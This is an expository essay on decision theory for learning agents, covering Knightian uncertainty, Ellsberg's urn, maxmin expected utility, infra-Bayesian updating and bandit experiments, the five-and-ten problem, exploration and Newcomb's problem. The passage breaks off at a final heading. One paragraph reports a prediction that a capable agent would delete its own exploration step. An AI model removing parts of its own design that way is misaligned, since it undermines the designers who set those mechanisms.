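A conservationist with no record of similar releases has no good reason to put the probability of disaster at 0.02 rather than 0.2. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. Knightian uncertainty now means having no grounds to assign a single probability. Some theorists conclude that an agent in this position should hold a set of probabilities and choose the policy whose lowest expected payoff across the set is highest.

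In the moth example, releasing the moth has an expected utility of about 0.86 if the risk to native plants is 0.02, and about 0.15 if the risk is 0.2. Uprooting the cactus by hand has a utility of 0.5 either way. An agent that considers every risk from 0.02 to 0.2 and plans for the worst compares 0.15 with 0.5, so it keeps uprooting. A Bayesian would have to settle on one figure for the risk, and her choice could decide whether she released the moth.

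### Ellsberg's urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) provides the best-known evidence that people sometimes decide this way. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Before someone draws one ball, you choose between bets I and II, and then between III and IV. Each bet pays $100 if the ball is one of its winning colours, and nothing otherwise.

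| Bet | Winning colours |
|---|---|
| I | Red only |
| II | Black only |
| III | Red and yellow |
| IV | Black and yellow |

Most people prefer I to II and IV to III. The first choice suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite, so no single set of probabilities can explain both. The choices also violate one of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle. Bets I and II pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do III and IV. Under the axiom, the payoff for yellow should therefore make no difference, and anyone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV.

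Ellsberg argued that these choices were not careless mistakes, because many reasonable people stand by them after thinking them over. Savage himself made the usual choices when Ellsberg tested him.

To describe such people, Ellsberg gives each bet the score

ρ · (expected payoff under the best guess) + (1 − ρ) · (lowest expected payoff),

where the lowest payoff is taken over all the distributions that the person finds reasonably possible, and ρ is her confidence in her best guess. Suppose her best guess is that there are as many black balls as yellow ones, but she considers every proportion possible. If ρ is 0.5, the four bets score about $33, $17, $50 and $67, which matches the usual choices. She doesn't expect the worst, but she acts as though bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than her best guess implies.

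A minority of people prefer the bets with unknown odds, and Ellsberg thought these people no less reasonable than the rest. His examples therefore support using more than one probability, but they don't show that everyone who does so should plan for the worst.

### The maxmin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, leave out the best guess. Their agent has a set C of probability distributions, and it values an act f at

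V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], over all distributions P in C.

It then chooses the act with the highest value, so it maximizes a minimum. C is a credal set, meaning that it is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every weighted average of its members). For a single event, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent's preferences satisfy five axioms exactly when the agent acts as though it follows this rule for some utility function and some credal set. Three of the axioms are standard, and the other two replace the usual independence axiom. Independence implies that if you are indifferent between two bets, tossing a coin to choose between them can't be better than either.

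A version of Ellsberg's problem with two urns shows why someone might reject this. Urn A has 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B has 100 black and red balls in an unknown proportion, and you think that between 40% and 60% of them are black. If the prize is $100, a bet on either colour from urn B has a worst expected payoff of $40. But if you toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, you have a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the worst expected payoff rises to $50, the same as for a bet on urn A.

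Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion allows this kind of hedging. It requires that a mixture of two equally good acts be at least as good as either. Their axiom of certainty-independence keeps part of the old rule. Mixing each of two acts with the same guaranteed payoff, in the same proportion, must not change which act the agent prefers.

Like Savage's theorem, this one does not require the agent's beliefs to be accurate. An agent can be consistent even if its credal set is much too wide, or is narrow and excludes the true distribution. If the set has only one member, the agent maximizes expected utility in the ordinary way. If the set contains every possible distribution, the agent judges each act only by its worst outcome.

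An agent that plans for the worst case may still explore. Suppose the courier puts the probability that the gate is open between 0.1 and 0.6. In the worst case, 0.1, a trial lowers her expected payoff by 0.4 on the first day and raises it by 0.05 on each later day, so she should try the shortcut if she has at least nine later days. If her interval extends down to 0, she should never try it. Likewise, an agent that puts the probability of a trap between 0.01 and 0.09 will plan as though it were 0.09. In the earlier example, that probability was enough to stop the agent from ever trying the new action, so a set of probabilities can preserve a mistake for as long as a bad prior can.

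### Betting against Omega

In these examples, a Bayesian with a sufficiently pessimistic prior would make the same choices as the worst-case agent. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* presents a bet for which this isn't true. Omega, a very good predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, each with a 1/2 probability that the answer is yes. Omega chooses one, and its opponent can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and an incorrect one loses $1.

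Bob, a Bayesian, expects to win 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05, so he bets. But Omega can predict both the answers and Bob's bets. If the two answers are independent, Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega can ask him a question that he will get wrong. His average payoff is therefore

0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475,

and over 100 rounds he loses an average of $47.50.

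A different prior wouldn't help Bob. If he suspects that Omega prefers to ask the first question when its answer is no, he will bet on no when he hears that question. Whatever his probabilities are, he gives the likelier answer at least 1/2, so he always expects to win at least five cents. If he notices after many rounds that the right answer has usually been no, he will switch to no, and Omega will predict that too. To refuse the bet, he would have to believe that his choice of bet influences the right answer, a strange view of cause and effect.

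Ingrid's credal set contains every distribution in which the four combinations of answers are equally likely, with no restriction on how Omega chooses its question. If she plans to bet on yes whichever question she hears, this is one of the worst distributions in the set.

| Answers to the two questions | Probability | Omega asks | Ingrid's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 1/4 | Either | $1.10 |
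| Yes, no | 1/4 | The second | −$1 |
| No, yes | 1/4 | The first | −$1 |
| No, no | 1/4 | Either | −$1 |

The expected payoff is again −$0.475. Every other plan that involves betting has a negative expected payoff under at least one distribution in the set. Declining is worth 0 under every distribution, so Ingrid declines.

If Omega is really a bookmaker who picks questions at random, her caution is wasted, but it costs her only five cents a round. The argument also depends on Omega being able to predict her bets. If she could bet by tossing a coin that Omega can't predict, she would be right half the time whichever question it asked, so she should accept.

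### Hypotheses about part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, extends the maxmin rule to agents that learn. Kosoy explains on the podcast AXRP how it deals with worlds too complicated for the agent to model. A Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set, which can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open.

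Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and one hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0. This hypothesis is the set of all distributions that give that pattern probability 1. The odd-numbered bits can be anything, including a sequence that no computer could produce. A Bayesian agent that averaged over all these possibilities would have to make definite predictions about the odd bits too. Its limited computing power would keep those predictions fairly simple, and they could be badly wrong.

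An infra-Bayesian agent also has a prior over its hypotheses. It values a policy by finding the policy's worst expected payoff under each hypothesis, then averaging these payoffs, weighted by the prior. Suppose the courier has two hypotheses about the shortcut. Under the first, its payoff each day is 1 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and otherwise 0. Under the second, the probability could be anything. If she gives the first hypothesis a weight of 0.9, the shortcut is worth 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54, and she takes it. If she gives it a weight of 0.8, the shortcut is worth 0.48, and she takes the main road.

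A worst-case agent assumes the worst only about what each hypothesis leaves open. If it learns a hypothesis that puts a low upper limit on the probability of an accident, it can plan using that limit. This answers the complaint that such an agent would never leave the house for fear of a meteor.

### Updating without abandoning a plan

The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it. Kosoy points out on AXRP that this can make an agent abandon its plan. Ellsberg's urn provides an example. Suppose a win has utility 1. Before the draw, bet III has a worst-case expected utility of 1/3 and bet IV has 2/3, so the agent chooses IV. It then learns that the ball isn't yellow, and someone offers to let it switch bets. Bet III now wins only if the ball is red, and bet IV only if it is black.

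| Black balls in the urn | Probability of red if not yellow | Probability of black if not yellow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Worst case | 1/3 | 0 |

The agent switches to III. Both bets would have won if the ball had been yellow, so an agent that switches gets exactly what it would have got by choosing III at the start. It originally judged that plan only half as good as IV. It could have predicted the switch before the draw, and would have paid to prevent it.

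The reversal happens because bet IV is a hedge. It wins on both black and yellow, and an urn with few black balls has many yellow ones. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, updating each distribution separately discards the yellow half of the hedge.

Infra-Bayesianism keeps track of that half by replacing each probability distribution with an affine measure. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe a version for problems with finitely many outcomes. An affine measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is a constant. It gives a payoff function f the value

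a(f) = λ · E_μ[f] + b.

The lower expectation of f is the lowest of these values across the set, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation.

When the agent makes an observation, it updates each affine measure in two steps:

1. It removes the histories that the observation has ruled out, without scaling up the probabilities of the others.
2. It adds to b the expected payoff from the histories it has just removed, which is λ times the sum of each one's probability under μ multiplied by its payoff.

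It then rescales the whole set so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1. The rescaling changes nothing in the urn example. There, λ starts at 1 and b at 0. After the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, b becomes the probability of drawing yellow, because both bets win on yellow.

| Black balls in the urn | Constant b | Value of III (b + probability of red) | Value of IV (b + probability of black) |
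|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 30 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Worst case | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The worst cases are the same as before the draw, so the agent keeps bet IV. If the agent had only one distribution, b would add the same amount to both bets, so it could not affect the choice. The rule would then be equivalent to Bayes' rule.

The calculation is also manageable in small problems. The values in this table change linearly with the number of black balls, so the agent could find the worst case from the first and last rows alone. Aryal and colleagues use the same fact in their program, which stores only the corners of each set, and the update creates no new corners.

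Someone might object that what would have happened with a yellow ball is irrelevant once the agent knows the ball isn't yellow. The infra-Bayesian reply is that an agent that ignores that outcome will end up following a plan it considered worse from the start. This reply is convincing if the agent still accepts the reasoning behind its original set, but less so if it has since found a flaw in that reasoning.

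### Two bandit experiments

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning. They checked that it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent when it has only one affine measure. They tested it on Newcomb's problem, in which the payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. Their other two experiments concern Knightian uncertainty.

In the first example, each of two arms gives a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of a reward is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. An unknown process, which may be hostile, sets new probabilities within these limits every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, because arm 2's worst case is 0.4 and arm 1's is 0.3. Compared with pulling arm 1, it loses at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per round in expectation. A Bayesian who is certain that arm 1 is better can lose up to 0.8 − 0.3 =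 0.5 per round.

The comparison is less impressive than it looks because the Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian who considered all the allowed combinations equally likely would also pull arm 2. But they argue that the stated limits don't determine a prior, so the Bayesian has to choose one and may choose badly.

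The infra-Bayesian agent also learns nothing in this experiment. If arm 1 always paid with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with probability 0.4, the agent would forgo an expected 0.3 per round forever. Aryal and colleagues call this the correct behaviour, since a hostile process could make arm 1 look good and then lower its payoff whenever the agent pulled it. But some bandit algorithms, such as Exp3, guard against this and still learn. They choose partly at random and have sublinear regret against the best single arm even when an adversary sets the payoffs. In the long run, such an algorithm would earn nearly 0.4 per round in the worst case, and more if arm 1 was better. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is an expected reward of at least 0.4 from the first round.

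In the second experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, each pull of the arm with the higher chance of reward also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm has the higher chance of reward, but none to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents assign probabilities to both. Some of them are greedy, and others use Thompson sampling.

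| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior that the world is risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
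| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the dangerous arm. If so, each such pull is 9.6 worse in expectation than pulling the other arm. In mostly risky worlds, the median infra-Bayesian agent therefore pulled the dangerous arm once, while the median greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled it about 63 times. An agent that pulls it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, so the greedy Bayesian probably kept pulling it until a catastrophe occurred.

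In mostly safe worlds, choosing the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret each round. The median infra-Bayesian agent had a regret of 39.6, so it chose that arm in 99 of the 100 rounds. It avoided the only arm that could have shown that the world was safe, so its caution went uncorrected. A greedy agent can keep a mistaken belief in the same way.

These results make a good case for worst-case planning when a designer may be very wrong about a serious danger. Agents lost about 600 through misplaced confidence and about 40 through misplaced caution. The results don't show that a set of probabilities always beats a single prior, because the greedy Bayesian with a prior of 0.99 did exactly as well in risky worlds. A much lower prior would have been enough. Once a greedy Bayesian knows which arm gives more reward, it stands to gain 0.4 from that arm in a safe world and lose 9.6 in a risky one, so it avoids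 the arm if it thinks the probability of a risky world is above 4%. Aryal and colleagues did not test a Bayesian that wrongly expected danger in mostly safe worlds. By the same arithmetic, it would have lost about as much as the infra-Bayesian agent.

The balance also depends on the size of the catastrophe. If it reduced the payoff by 50 instead of 1,000, the dangerous arm would have an expected payoff of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, still below the other arm's 0.3. The infra-Bayesian agent would go on avoiding it, losing 0.4 per round in safe worlds to avoid losing 0.1 per round in risky ones. Savage suggested minimizing the largest possible regret instead of maximizing the lowest expected payoff. An agent that does this would choose the dangerous arm.

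Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret is still linear. Their program also handles only small sets of hypotheses, and only problems in which the state doesn't change. The dangerous arm is not a trap in the sense of Heaven or Hell, because an agent that suffers a catastrophe can pull the safe arm in the next round and do as well from then on as if nothing had happened.

### What low regret guarantees

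Infra-Bayesian theory does include results on sublinear regret, but it defines regret differently. Under a given hypothesis, an agent's regret is its worst-case loss minus the lowest worst-case loss of any policy. By this measure, an agent can learn any class of bandits in which each arm has a credal set instead of fixed odds. It can do this by usually pulling the arm with the best average so far and testing the others less and less often. Kosoy has also proved a result for problems with finitely many states, provided the agent can always get from any state to any other.

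These guarantees can protect an agent in a world that none of its hypotheses fully describes. Consider again the sequence with a 1 in every position that isn't divisible by a square larger than 1. Suppose the agent loses 10 for each 1, loses 1 for taking action Y, and loses nothing for taking action X. A flawed policy takes Y for as long as the observations follow this sequence, and X forever after the first deviation. As in the earlier example, this flaw hardly affects the expected loss of a Bayesian agent that considers the sequence extremely unlikely.

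Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent has the hypothesis that every position divisible by 4 or 9 contains a 0, while the others can contain anything. The worst case for an agent that always takes X is a 1 in all the other positions, which make up two-thirds of the total, for an average loss of 6.67. About 60.8% of the positions in the sequence contain a 1, so an adversary that produced it exactly would trick an agent with the flawed policy into taking Y every time, raising its average loss from 6.08 to 7.08. The flawed policy therefore has a regret of at least 0.41 per round under this hypothesis, and a policy with low regret can't have the flaw.

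The protection disappears if the hypothesis leaves too much unspecified. Suppose the agent knows only that every position divisible by 4 contains a 0. An adversary could then put a 1 everywhere else, causing an average loss of 7.5. This is more than the 7.08 it could cause by following the sequence, so it would have no reason to trick the agent. The flawed policy would have almost no regret, and the theorem would not exclude it.

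Critics illustrate the same weakness with a hot stove. Suppose an agent has learned that touching the stove always adds a loss of 1, but its hypothesis allows the rest of its life to add anything from 0 to 10 per round. Low regret under this hypothesis guarantees only that the average loss won't be much above 10. If the rest of its life adds only 5 per round, the agent could touch the stove in every round, lose 6 on average, and still satisfy the guarantee. This result is awkward because the original hope was that an agent could learn a simple fact about stoves without understanding the whole world.

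Many sensible agents probably wouldn't behave like this, even though the theorem allows it. A natural algorithm picks a plausible hypothesis and follows the best policy for it, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. But this good behaviour depends on the details of the algorithm, and the regret guarantee does not ensure it.

A second reply is to add hypotheses that limit how bad the rest of life can be, for instance to an average loss of 5. But it is hard to choose the period for the average. A hypothesis might require at least 35 good observations in every 100, but a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck would eventually violate any such limit. Averaging over the agent's whole life avoids that problem. But if hypotheses can refer to the agent's lifespan, one of them might be that the stove burns for the first half of the agent's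 life and then turns things to gold. The agent could test this only by burning itself for half its life.

### Worst cases without a way back

Infra-Bayesianism has no general solution to traps. A single distribution is a credal set with one member, so any ordinary environment can be an infra-Bayesian hypothesis. The two worlds of Heaven or Hell therefore still form a class that no agent can learn. If the agent puts both worlds in one credal set, each action has a worst-case value of 0. Choosing by coin toss raises the worst-case value to 0.5 if nothing in the environment can predict the toss, which is the same limit as before. On AXRP, Kosoy treats irreversible mistakes as a separate question.

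The maxmin rule can still help an agent choose between dangers it knows something about. If a surgical robot has good evidence that one procedure is fatal at most 1% of the time and another at most 5%, and they are otherwise alike, it should choose the first. If it knows nothing about either procedure, the upper limit on the risk of death is 100% for both, and the rule gives it no reason to prefer one. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent asks its mentor when every action has a worst-case value of 0. A robot without a mentor would need another way to lower the limit for at least one procedure, such as hospital records or tests on a model where a mistake does no lasting harm.

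## Valuing actions the agent never takes

An agent that refuses to try an action still needs some estimate of what the action would lead to. In Savage's theory the agent can always form one, because an act is a function from states to consequences, and the agent can evaluate the function without choosing the act. Evidential decision theory works differently. It treats the agent's action as one more event in the world, and the value of an action A is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given A:

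V(A) = Σ P(outcome | A) · u(outcome).

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why an agent might need to reason about its own choices. A real agent is part of the world it models, and that world may contain copies of the agent or people who predict it. The agent can then reason about its choice like any other fact, and may become certain of what it will choose before it acts. If it is certain that it won't take action A, then P(A) = 0, and the probability of an outcome given A is 0/0, which is undefined.

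### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If it is certain that it will take the five, the laws of probability allow it to believe anything about what would happen if it took the ten. If it believes, for example, that it would get nothing, it takes the five as expected and gets no evidence about what taking the ten would do. The agent makes this mistake even though it can see both bills, whereas the courier could not see whether the gate was open.

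Demski and Garrabrant show that a proof can even lead an agent to make this mistake. Their agent knows its own program and searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

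1. Suppose that a proof of P exists. The agent finds it and takes the five.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the five is worth 5.
3. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, it follows that P is provable.

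An agent with enough time to search therefore finds a proof of P and takes the five. More thought doesn't help, because the proof contains no error.

AIXI avoids this problem because it treats its actions as inputs to the environment and doesn't predict them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant that predicts its actions and observations together. Wyeth and Hutter consider a trivial environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and the reward always equals its choice. For some sequences of choices, the agent's probability for the correct reward never converges to 1. They assume an adversary picks the choices, and they don't know whether the agent's own policy would ever produce such a sequence. They also prove that a standard rescaling of the agent's probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment.

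### Giving every action a chance

*edt solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* points out that the agent's mistaken estimate of what it would get by taking the ten becomes correct as soon as it gives that action any positive probability. The standard fix is therefore to make the agent take every action with at least a small probability ε. If ε is 0.01, an agent that thinks the ten is worthless will still take it about once in 100 rounds, receive $10 and change its mind. From then on it takes the five in 1% of rounds, which costs it an average of five cents a round.

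An agent that reasons by proof can use a version called the chicken rule. If it proves that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. As long as its logic is sound, no such proof exists, so the rule never triggers. But with the rule in place, step 1 of the argument above fails, because the agent can't rule out in advance that the rule will make it take the ten.

Choosing ε involves a trade-off. *Musings on Exploration* notes that estimates are worse for unlikely actions, because the agent divides by the action's probability, which magnifies any error. Suppose the agent's estimate of P(outcome and A) is wrong by 0.001. Its estimate of P(outcome | A) is then wrong by 0.01 if it takes A with probability 0.1, and by 0.1 if it takes A with probability 0.01.

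Decision theorists disagree about whether forced trials belong in a theory of rational choice. In the discussion of *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, one commenter called them "a hack" and argued that an agent's natural uncertainty about what it will do should be enough, since an agent that hasn't finished thinking might still find a good argument for any of its options. Another commenter replied that nearly all bandit algorithms need exploration to correct low estimates. The answer was that early trials in a bandit problem provide information for later rounds, whereas a trial in a single choice only makes a formula well defined.

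That distinction seems right, since an agent that faces the two bills only once gains nothing from a 1% chance of taking the wrong one. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* suggests, as a partial defence, that a powerful agent could simulate simpler versions of itself facing the same choice and learn from the ones that explored. The agent would then have evidence about a choice it makes only once, if the simpler versions resemble it closely enough.

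*Musings on Exploration* also predicts that a capable agent would delete its own exploration step, because it would estimate that it could do better without exploring. One reply is that the agent might keep the step if it understood that it couldn't evaluate its alternatives without it.

### Newcomb's problem

Forced trials can mislead an agent even over many rounds if somebody predicts what it will do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains 1 unit of reward. An opaque box contains 10 units if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

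*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) sets out Nozick's two conflicting arguments. If the agent takes both boxes, an accurate predictor has probably foreseen it, so the agent gets only 1. But the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and either way the agent gets 1 more by taking both. Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing if the predictor is accurate enough. Causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of an action, recommends two-boxing. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) adds that the agent must have time to think after the predictor has acted. If it had to decide earlier, its deliberation might influence the prediction, and the two theories might agree.

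How accurate must the predictor be for one-boxing to pay? Aryal and colleagues consider an agent that one-boxes with probability p and a predictor with accuracy α, from 0.5 for pure guesswork to 1 for perfection. The predictor expects one-boxing with probability

q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The opaque box adds 10 with probability q if the agent takes it, which it does in either case. The transparent box adds 1 with probability 1 − p. The expected reward is therefore

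10q + (1 − p) = p(20α − 11) + 11 − 10α.

This rises with p if 20α is more than 11, so one-boxing is best when α is above 0.55 and two-boxing is best when it is below.

| Predictor's accuracy | Always one-box | Always two-box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on this problem with predictors of different accuracy, and it chose the best policy every time. But they had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so, as they acknowledge, it had nothing to learn. Any agent that applied the formula above to each policy would have made the same choices. The test shows that the program can evaluate whole policies correctly, but not how an agent could discover the connection between its policy and the prediction.

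### What random trials leave out

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of this connection. Suppose a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving may have the better record. Once the car drives carefully every day, people learn that it always gives way and start cutting in front of it. The random trials measured the effect of driving carefully on one day, but not the effect of being known as a careful driver.

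The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor knows the agent's probabilities but can't tell when the agent is exploring. Suppose the agent makes its less common choice 1% of the time, and the opaque box contains 10 with probability equal to the agent's chance of one-boxing.

| Usual choice | Average when it one-boxes | Average when it two-boxes | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
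| One-boxing | 9.9 | 10.9 | 9.91 |
| Two-boxing | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 |

An agent that usually one-boxes finds that it gets 1 more on the rare occasions when it two-boxes. It switches to two-boxing, and its average payoff falls from 9.91 to 1.09. If it then tries one-boxing again, it gets even less, so it has no reason to switch back. Its estimates for both actions are correct throughout.

Bell and colleagues prove a general result about agents like this one, which learn a value for each action and increasingly take the action with the highest value. Let q(a | π) be the expected reward for action a when the agent's policy is π. A policy π is strongly ratifiable if every action the agent sometimes takes under π has the highest q(a | π) of all available actions. If the agent's values become accurate whenever its policy settles down, it can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy. If some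 other action were better under the policy the agent had settled on, the agent would eventually learn this and move away from that policy.

In Newcomb's problem with this kind of predictor, two-boxing is worth more than one-boxing under every policy, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always two-box, even though the best policy is to always one-box. Bell and colleagues note that the problem becomes an ordinary one if the predictor instead forecasts each actual choice, including exploratory ones, with fixed accuracy. A standard learner can then discover that one-boxing pays more.

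The theorem assumes that the agent's value estimates are accurate even for actions it has almost stopped taking, which normally requires endless exploration. Without accurate estimates for those actions, the agent's final policy need only be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions it still takes have equal value. Any policy that always takes the same action, such as one-boxing, meets this condition, so an agent that stopped exploring early could stay with the best policy by luck. Endless exploration corrects the agent's mistake about the ten-dollar bill, but here it leads the agent away from the best policy.

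Sometimes the ratifiable policy is also the best one. In the Death in Damascus problem, you choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts you will be. The best policy is to choose by a fair coin toss, and this is the only strongly ratifiable policy. But an agent that nearly always takes the action it values most can't converge to a coin toss, so it never settles on one policy. Bell and colleagues simulated a similar problem where the best policy was to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They found that an agent could learn this policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

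Daniel Kokotajlo made a related objection to forced trials in a comment on Demski's *XOR Blackmail & Causality* (2017). If you betray a partner because of a random exploration step, she may forgive you, but if you betray her on purpose, she may not. The trial gives you a well-defined estimate of what follows a betrayal, but that estimate is wrong for a deliberate one. Demski mostly agreed, but replied that an agent that has to learn the structure of its situation must sometimes actually explore.

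### Exploring predictably

To make the agent's trials foreseeable, *Predictable Exploration* proposes that the agent choose them by a rule that others can work out. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor would then know when the agent was about to try one-boxing, and would fill the opaque box. The agent would get 10 from one-boxing and 1 from two-boxing, so it would learn to one-box.

The proposal has two difficulties. First, if the agent can also work out the rule, it knows which action it will take, and the probabilities given any other action are undefined again. Second, others can exploit an agent they can predict. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the other player could predict when the agent will try cooperating, that player could safely defect each time, and the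 agent would learn from these trials to defect.

For the second difficulty, *Predictable Exploration* suggests trying out policies instead of single actions. One such policy is to cooperate with a slightly higher probability than you estimate for the other player. A player who can see this policy has a reason to cooperate. But a shrewder player might keep defecting until you try a policy more generous to her.

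To address the first difficulty, the agent could choose its policy at an early stage, before it has thought long enough to predict its own trials. Other agents that have thought for longer can predict them. The agent then thinks for longer and uses the policy to choose an action. This only works if the agent knows enough at the early stage to choose a sensible policy, and *Predictable Exploration* leaves open how to tell when it does. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* adds that the agent knows by the later stage whether it is exploring, so if it uses its new knowledge to re-evaluate its actions, some of them have a probability of zero again.

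### Hypotheses that make promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the undefined probabilities by never assigning a value to an action the agent doesn't take. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between a sure 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure 0.5 and 0 if it chooses the gamble. Whichever option the agent takes, the other would have paid more, so an agent that always knew the value of both and took the better one would contradict itself.

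They also object to judging agents by regret when regret means the shortfall from the best action with the prediction held fixed. In their version of Newcomb's problem, if an agent one-boxes with probability p, one-boxing pays 1/4 + p/2 and two-boxing pays p/4 more. An agent that always one-boxes earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, while one that always two-boxes earns only 0.25 but has zero regret. Regret measured against the best policy, as in earlier sections, doesn't have this flaw.

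In their theory, the agent makes a choice in each round and estimates its reward, which is between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward for it. The agent must meet two requirements:

1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it again and again by taking the recommended action. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if its record, the sum of reward minus promise over all the tests, falls without limit.

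Suppose the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. One hypothesis recommends the ten and promises 1. The agent receives 1 every time it tests this hypothesis, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0, and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimate must be 1. By the first requirement, the agent's average reward must also approach 1, so it must take the ten in nearly every round. A hypothesis that promises 0 for the ten has no influence on the agent, because 0 never exceeds the agent's estimate.

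Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward.

| Recommendation | Promise | Wealth | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the five | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Take the ten | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Take the five | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

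The second hypothesis wins, pays 0.6 and receives 1, so its wealth rises to 1. It can now bid 1 in every round, and no other bid can beat it. The third hypothesis promises too much, so if it ever had enough wealth to bid 0.9 and won, it would lose 0.4.

Every hypothesis also receives a regular allowance. The allowances shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so even a hypothesis with a terrible record can eventually accumulate enough for another test if it keeps predicting a higher value than the agent's estimate.

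The auction involves no randomness, so a predictor that can run the agent's program can foresee when the agent will test a hypothesis. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem does this perfectly. A hypothesis that recommends one-boxing and estimates the reward at the full 10, rescaled to fit between 0 and 1, is then correct every time, and the agent learns to one-box. The agent might not learn this if the predictor knew only how often the agent usually one-boxes, because the opaque box would then be empty on the rare occasions when the agent tested one-boxing.

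### Testing when there are traps

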